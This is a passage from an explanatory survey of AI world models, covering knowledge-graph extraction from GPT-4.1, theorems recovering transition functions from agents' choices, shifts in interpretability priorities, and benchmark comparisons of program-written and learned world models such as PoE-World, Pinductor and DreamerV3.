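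About 75 percent of the triples were true, both in an automated check of 1,000 and in a manual check of 100. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that accuracy held steady as the questions moved to more obscure entities. But accuracy doesn't measure how faithfully the graph represents the model, because a faithful graph has to include any false beliefs GPT-4.1 holds. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for building such graphs from any model, is designed to keep false beliefs. It also treats the graph as a lower bound on what the model knows, since the wording of a question affects the answer.

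Some errors clearly come from the extraction. Merging "founder" with "founder of", for example, makes companies appear to have founded their founders. Other errors seem to come from the model. Marriage is mutual, but the graph contained both directions for only 16 percent of spouse triples. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 again about 100 of the missing reverse triples, it gave the right spouse 9 percent of the time, no answer 13 percent of the time, and a made-up name otherwise. They conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, which seems too strong. GPT-4.1 may correctly classify marriage as symmetric and still fail to produce a celebrity's name when asked about the less famous spouse. Either way, a program that applied the symmetry rule to the graph would add facts that GPT-4.1 can't reliably produce.

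The categories are inconsistent too. The relation "children" has both names and numbers as objects. When GPT-4.1 wrote a general hierarchy of subjects, it gave science, technology, engineering and mathematics their own branches beside the arts and humanities, but in a sample of 1,000 entities, 60 percent fell under humanities and only 0.2 percent under science. An ontology that a model writes on request is therefore a poor guide to how its knowledge is distributed.

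*GPTKB 2.0* (2026) addresses one of these problems by working out which entity each name refers to while building the graph. The graph has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

Any such graph is only a summary. GPT-4.1 doesn't use it, so correcting a triple doesn't change the model. The answers also might not reflect the model's own categories. Christiano and colleagues warned that it could become unclear whether language models use words to explain their beliefs or merely to predict what a person would say, and asking more questions can't settle that.

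### A transition function from an agent's choices

Predicting what happens after an action requires a transition function as well as facts and features. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a function can be recovered from a sufficiently capable agent's choices, without access to its activations.

Suppose that turning a key opens a stiff lock with some unknown probability p. A robot will turn the key nine times, locking the door again after each success. It has to aim for either exactly six successes or exactly seven, and its first action shows which it has chosen. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use choices of this kind. In n attempts, exactly r + 1 successes are more likely than exactly r when

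p > (r + 1) / (n + 1)

A robot that chooses well will prefer seven to six only if p is above 0.7, and eight to seven only if p is above 0.8. If it chooses seven over both six and eight, p lies between 0.7 and 0.8. More attempts narrow the range.

Richens and colleagues assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. For every goal made of up to n steps, it must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The error in the recovered probability P̂ is then at most

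|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. Lu and colleagues derive a tighter limit for one transition at a time:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a lock that opens 80 percent of the time, the two limits are:

| Steps in the longest goal, n | Failure rate, δ | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
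| 9 | 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.083 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.026 |

Agents that handle longer goals must therefore encode more accurate probabilities. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

No real agent is likely to meet these assumptions fully. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will violate any such guarantee once goals are long enough, so they check transitions separately. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent in a known simulator but can't be used to find out how an unknown world works.

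In a more encouraging experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the recovered transition function had a low average error that shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to some worlds that the agent sees only in part, though nothing can be recovered if every state looks the same.

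A planner could run the recovered function directly, which it couldn't do with a list of features. But the experimenter supplies the list of states, so the method assumes an ontology instead of finding one. It also recovers the world's true probabilities, within the error limit, rather than the agent's beliefs about them. Recovering the beliefs requires assuming that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model. Nor does the theorem show that the agent uses a model to choose, because an agent that looked up the right choice for every goal in a vast table would also meet the theorem's conditions.

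### Where practice stands

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from complete extraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how they interact, but it now mostly pursues work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without showing their reasoning in text.

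These aims need less than a full ontology. For example, the *Jacobian lens* uses one linear map per layer to read concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. The output is a list of words, so it inherits human categories and can leave out who does what to whom.

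Some researchers have returned to studying single neurons, which many had considered too mixed in meaning to be useful. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises two posts in which the company Goodfire argues that neurons are easier to interpret than assumed. Goodfire found that most neurons respond in only one kind of context and for one reason. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, and automatically written descriptions could predict when neurons respond.

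If this holds up, researchers may be able to read much of a network's vocabulary without first training an autoencoder. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to those labs' unpublished designs, and that interpretability is also supposed to predict behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations.

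## How do explicit and learned world models compare on the same tasks?

A developer can give an agent a world model by having a language model write one as a program, or by training a network to predict what happens next. When researchers have tried both in the same environment, the program-writing approach has usually needed far less experience. But the two approaches rarely start with the same information. A program-writing system typically receives a list of objects and uses a language model trained on text about similar games, while the network starts with random weights and may have to learn from images.

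### Sokoban and Atari

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) reports that its system wrote a working model of the game from the system's first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes.

WorldCoder again started with the objects already identified, and GPT-4, which wrote the code, had almost certainly been trained on text about Sokoban. That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, since GPT-4 solved only 15 percent of basic levels when it chose the moves directly. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, which is much less likely to have been in GPT-4's training data.

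A single program of this kind struggles with Atari games, where many things move at once. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs instead. One might predict only that touching a skull kills the player. The system turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution pᵢ and multiplies them:

p(next state | history) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state | history)^θᵢ

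The weight θᵢ depends on how well program i fits the recorded play. Suppose one program with weight 2 gives "the player moves left" a probability of 0.9, and another with weight 0.5 gives it 0.2. The products are 0.9² × 0.2^0.5 = 0.362 for moving left and 0.1² × 0.8^0.5 = 0.009 for not moving left, so the combined probability of moving left is about 98 percent. Lowering a bad program's weight can therefore remove its influence without rewriting the other programs.

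Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on rearranged versions with more opponents or a new map. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player reached the first key.

| Agent | Steps of play | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma | Montezuma, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | up to 3,000 | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
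| WorldCoder | up to 3,000 | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, learns which actions bring reward without building a world model, so the table compares an explicit model with no model at all. PoE-World learned faster but still lost at Pong, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. The scores of 100 also don't reflect every attempt, because PoE-World's planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts on the original map and four of nine on the new one.

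The two program-writing systems also had help from a demonstration and an object detector. Each system started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which showed how objects move but not how to win. The detector supplied the position and speed of everything on the screen, and the researchers had to patch it by hand for each game.

Later tests are less favourable to PoE-World. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model correctly predicted the next state in Montezuma's Revenge after the agent's chosen action. PoE-World scored 0.3 percent, and their own system, which writes one complete simulator, scored 48.7 percent. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote a controller for Pong without a world model. The controller scored 18 after about 25,000 steps of play, compared with −17 for PoE-World. Pong evidently doesn't require an explicit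 world model, although a planner can use the same world model for many goals, while a controller serves only one.

### Programs against DreamerV3

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is one of the best-known learned world models. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts the next latent state from the chosen action. In simplified form:

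zₜ = encoder(observationₜ, earlier states and actions)

ẑₜ₊₁ = dynamics(zₜ, actionₜ)

Another network predicts the reward for each latent state. Nobody tells the system that a door exists, but if the lock affects the agent's future observations or rewards, training pushes the network to store the lock's status somewhere in z. The system then runs the dynamics forward from moments in its past experience, without using the real environment. A *policy*, a network that chooses actions, is trained on these predicted futures. When the agent has to act, the policy picks an action without searching. MuZero, another learned model that *Schema* (2026) describes, searches a tree of predicted futures instead.

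*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) compares DreamerV3 with the paper's own system, Pinductor. In Pinductor, a language model writes programs for the starting state, the effects of actions, the agent's observations and the reward. Most of the tasks are small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the nine cells around it.

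The system observes only part of the state, so it can't check a program's predictions against the full state directly. Instead, it keeps a set of guesses about the state and uses the program to predict how each one changes. It then gives each guess a weight proportional to exp(−d/κ), where d is the difference between the observation the guess predicts and the agent's actual observation, and κ sets how much error to tolerate. A program scores well if its guesses keep matching the observations. A planner uses the same guesses to choose actions.

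Both systems received the same demonstrations, ten for most tasks. Pinductor also received a description of the task and a format for the state, with fields such as position and carried object. It then played three more episodes. DreamerV3 received no description but played 1,000 episodes after the demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of episodes each system won.

| System | Corners | Lava | Unlock | Four rooms | Block | Minesweeper (easy) |
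|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinductor | 83 | 83 | 53 | 80 | 60 | 67 |
| DreamerV3 with demonstrations | 97 | 39 | 87 | 91 | 75 | 20 |
| DreamerV3 without demonstrations | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Language model choosing moves directly | 23 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 67 |
| True rules with Pinductor's planner | 93 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 97 | 60 |

DreamerV3 did much better than Pinductor on Unlock, which is nearly the same as the example of the robot and the locked door. But DreamerV3's success on most tasks depended on the demonstrations. Pinductor's main advantage is that it played about 1/330 as many episodes as DreamerV3, at a similar computing cost.

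Much of that saving comes from the description. Without it, Pinductor's average reward fell from 0.59 to 0 on Lava and from 0.43 to 0.13 on Four rooms, and Pinductor scored lower than DreamerV3 with demonstrations on all four grid tasks. The comparison is also limited because Six and colleagues used the smallest version of DreamerV3, and their results without demonstrations come from a single training run.

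### One wrong rule

In Block, a gripper sorts numbered blocks into a tower but sees only the column it is above. Block is small enough that Six and colleagues could check Pinductor's programs on all 423,360 combinations of state and action. In 63 percent of the test episodes, the program was exactly right, and the agent earned about as much reward as it did with the true rules. In the rest, the program contained one mistake, and the agent earned no reward. The program moved the gripper to the opposite end of the row when it should have stayed at the edge.

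The demonstrations never showed the gripper being pushed against the edge, so they were consistent with both rules. Further play did not reliably correct the mistake, and three runs that began with a correct program later developed the same mistake. A person who read the code could fix it with a one-line change.

Some errors do less harm. On Lava, runs that ended with an inexact program earned an average of 0.46, compared with 0.51 for those that ended with an exact one.

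### Vectors and rules from the same data

The comparison with DreamerV3 changes several things at once. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, come closer to isolating the form of the world model. They used nine planning domains, such as a ferry that carries cars, and wrote out each state as text. Their system, EmbedPlan, uses a language model to turn the text into a vector. A small network then predicts the vector for the next state:

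ĥ(next state) = T(h(state), h(action))

EmbedPlan compares this prediction with a list of real states and picks the closest. When trained on other transitions from the same problems, it ranked the right state among the top five of 128 in 99.7 percent of cases.

The harder test uses problems from the same domain with new objects or arrangements. For three domains, the researchers also ran a program that infers STRIPS rules from the same recorded transitions. This program received each state as a list of separate facts.

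| Method | Right state in the top five (%) | Right state ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS rules inferred from facts | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Small network given the facts | 76.3 | 37.1 |
| Small network given counts of short letter sequences | 79.4 | 41.9 |
| Small network given language-model vectors (EmbedPlan) | 56.8 | 21.4 |
| Predicting that nothing changes | 36.5 | 3.3 |

Giving the network separate facts helped, but most of the gap to the STRIPS rules remained. A rule learned from one car applies to every car, whereas the network has to generalise from the cars it has seen. In Ferry and Logistics, most of the new transitions involved actions on particular objects that the network had not seen.

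The language-model vectors did poorly partly because they barely change after an action, since most of the text stays the same. With one of the language models, listing the same facts in a different order changed the vector more than applying an action did. The letter counts don't have this problem, and they did better without any symbols. The states follow a fixed template, which suits both rules and letter counts, and Shlomi and colleagues have not yet tested descriptions in free prose.

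EmbedPlan did little better than chance on entirely new domains. It ranked the right state in its top five 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for guessing. A program that infers rules would have no rules for a new domain's actions either.

Vectors also drift when a system predicts several steps ahead. When EmbedPlan fed its raw predictions back in on Ferry, it ranked the right state first 47 percent of the time from the second step onwards. Replacing each prediction with the nearest real state raised this to 94 percent. The sequences averaged only about two steps, though, and the fix requires a list of possible states.

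### Images and continuous motion

The states in all these tasks are easy to write down. Continuous motion is harder to capture in a program, because the program needs accurate numbers as well as the right rules. In early tests on CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, Pinductor and a similar system did poorly. Some of their programs had sensible equations of motion, so Six and colleagues suspect the problem was fitting the numbers.

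Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the environment's source code, which is a perfect explicit world model. The agent wrote controllers and could test them in the environment. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, it reached 80 percent success after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. The agent also did better at landing a simulated spacecraft, but DreamerV3 scored higher on a two-legged walking robot, even though the agent had the exact physics.

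Without the source code, the agent still succeeded in every episode of the four grid worlds and landed the spacecraft slightly better than with it. Access to the code raised its score on the easier walking task from 236 to 296. The coding agent's general ability therefore seems to explain most of the reduction in the experience needed. The study compares DreamerV3 with written controllers, so it doesn't test whether a program can predict walking as well as a network can.

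Images pose a different problem, because a program needs something to turn pixels into symbols. Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, avoids this step. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on recordings of Minecraft. One network compresses each frame. Another predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and actions, starting with random noise and refining it in four steps. Most of the training video doesn't need a record of the player's actions.

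Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of Minecraft and was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen from raw pixels. Nobody has tested a program-writing system on the same recordings, so the two approaches can't be compared directly on this task. But PoE-World, which writes programs, needed a hand-patched object detector for Pong, and detection would probably be harder in Minecraft, which has far more kinds of object.

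### Networks with a slot for each object

An *object-centric* network is a middle case. It divides its latent state into slots, z₁ to z_K, and learns to use each one for a different object. C-SWM, a 2020 network by Thomas Kipf, Elise van der Pol and Max Welling, predicts a change for each slot from its own contents, the other slots and the action:

next zₖ = zₖ + Δₖ(all slots, action)

The same small network computes the change for every slot, so what it learns about one key can apply to another, much as a rule with variables does. But no slot has a label such as "key", and the network may put two objects in one slot or split one object between two slots.

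Tang and colleagues think that such networks have the advantage of learning from raw images, but transfer less well than code and need more data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that dividing the world into parts is a separate choice from using code, since a program can be one large block and a network can have parts. Their results support this. WorldCoder and PoE-World both write code, but only PoE-World, which uses many small programs, reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of the benefit that people attribute to symbols may therefore come from dividing the world into parts. A network with slots would test this well, but none of these comparisons includes one.

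### The comparison so far

| | Programs and explicit rules | Learned latent models |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Often tens to thousands of steps, plus a language model's prior knowledge | Often hundreds of thousands of steps or more |
| New combinations of objects | Inferred rules almost always right on new planning problems (one study) | Right state in the top five 57 percent of the time (one study) |
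| Changed rules | WorldCoder learned Sokoban with teleporters (one study) | No direct comparison |
| Noise and continuous motion | Poor results on CartPole (one study) | DreamerV3 beat written controllers at walking (one study) |
| Computing cost | Pinductor's was similar to DreamerV3's (one study) | DreamerV3's was similar to Pinductor's (one study) |
| Inspection and repair | Researchers traced Block's failures to one rule, but automatic repair was unreliable (one study) | No direct comparison |

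Only the first row is based on several studies, and it does not include the text the language model was trained on before it wrote any code.

### Programs, latent prediction or both

One argument for programs is that experience is hard to gather outside a simulator. A household robot can't try a door a million times, but it can watch someone use a key and write down a rule. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, adds that a program runs the same way every time, so people can test it separately from the language model that wrote it. Learned models can also make strange mistakes even with plenty of data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite a neural model of a game that still predicted players walking through walls after learning from almost 100 hours of observations.

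Those who favour latent prediction can reply that a program predicts only what its vocabulary covers. Someone has to decide that latches matter before a rule can mention them, whereas a network can learn this from video of drawers that fail to open. Recordings are also much easier to collect than live experience, which weakens the argument that programs need less data. Program-writing systems also rely on a language model to keep their data needs low, and that model is itself a network that learned from an enormous amount of text.

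The argument for combining explicit and learned models is that their strengths lie in different parts of the problem. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules and state of a visual world in code, and a learned video model turns that state into images. Programs can also help train networks. PPO needed about 200,000 steps in the real game of Pong to do better than random play when it was first trained in PoE-World's model of the game, compared with a million without that training. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* proposes using explicit models for companies and financial systems, but only as an upper layer in smart factories, and considers them poorly suited to driving on open roads. It bases these recommendations on the properties of each setting, not on experiments.

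A hybrid that acts on camera images still needs a network to supply the right symbols. The case for hybrids therefore depends on whether networks can learn to supply those symbols reliably without manual fixes like the ones PoE-World needed for two Atari games.
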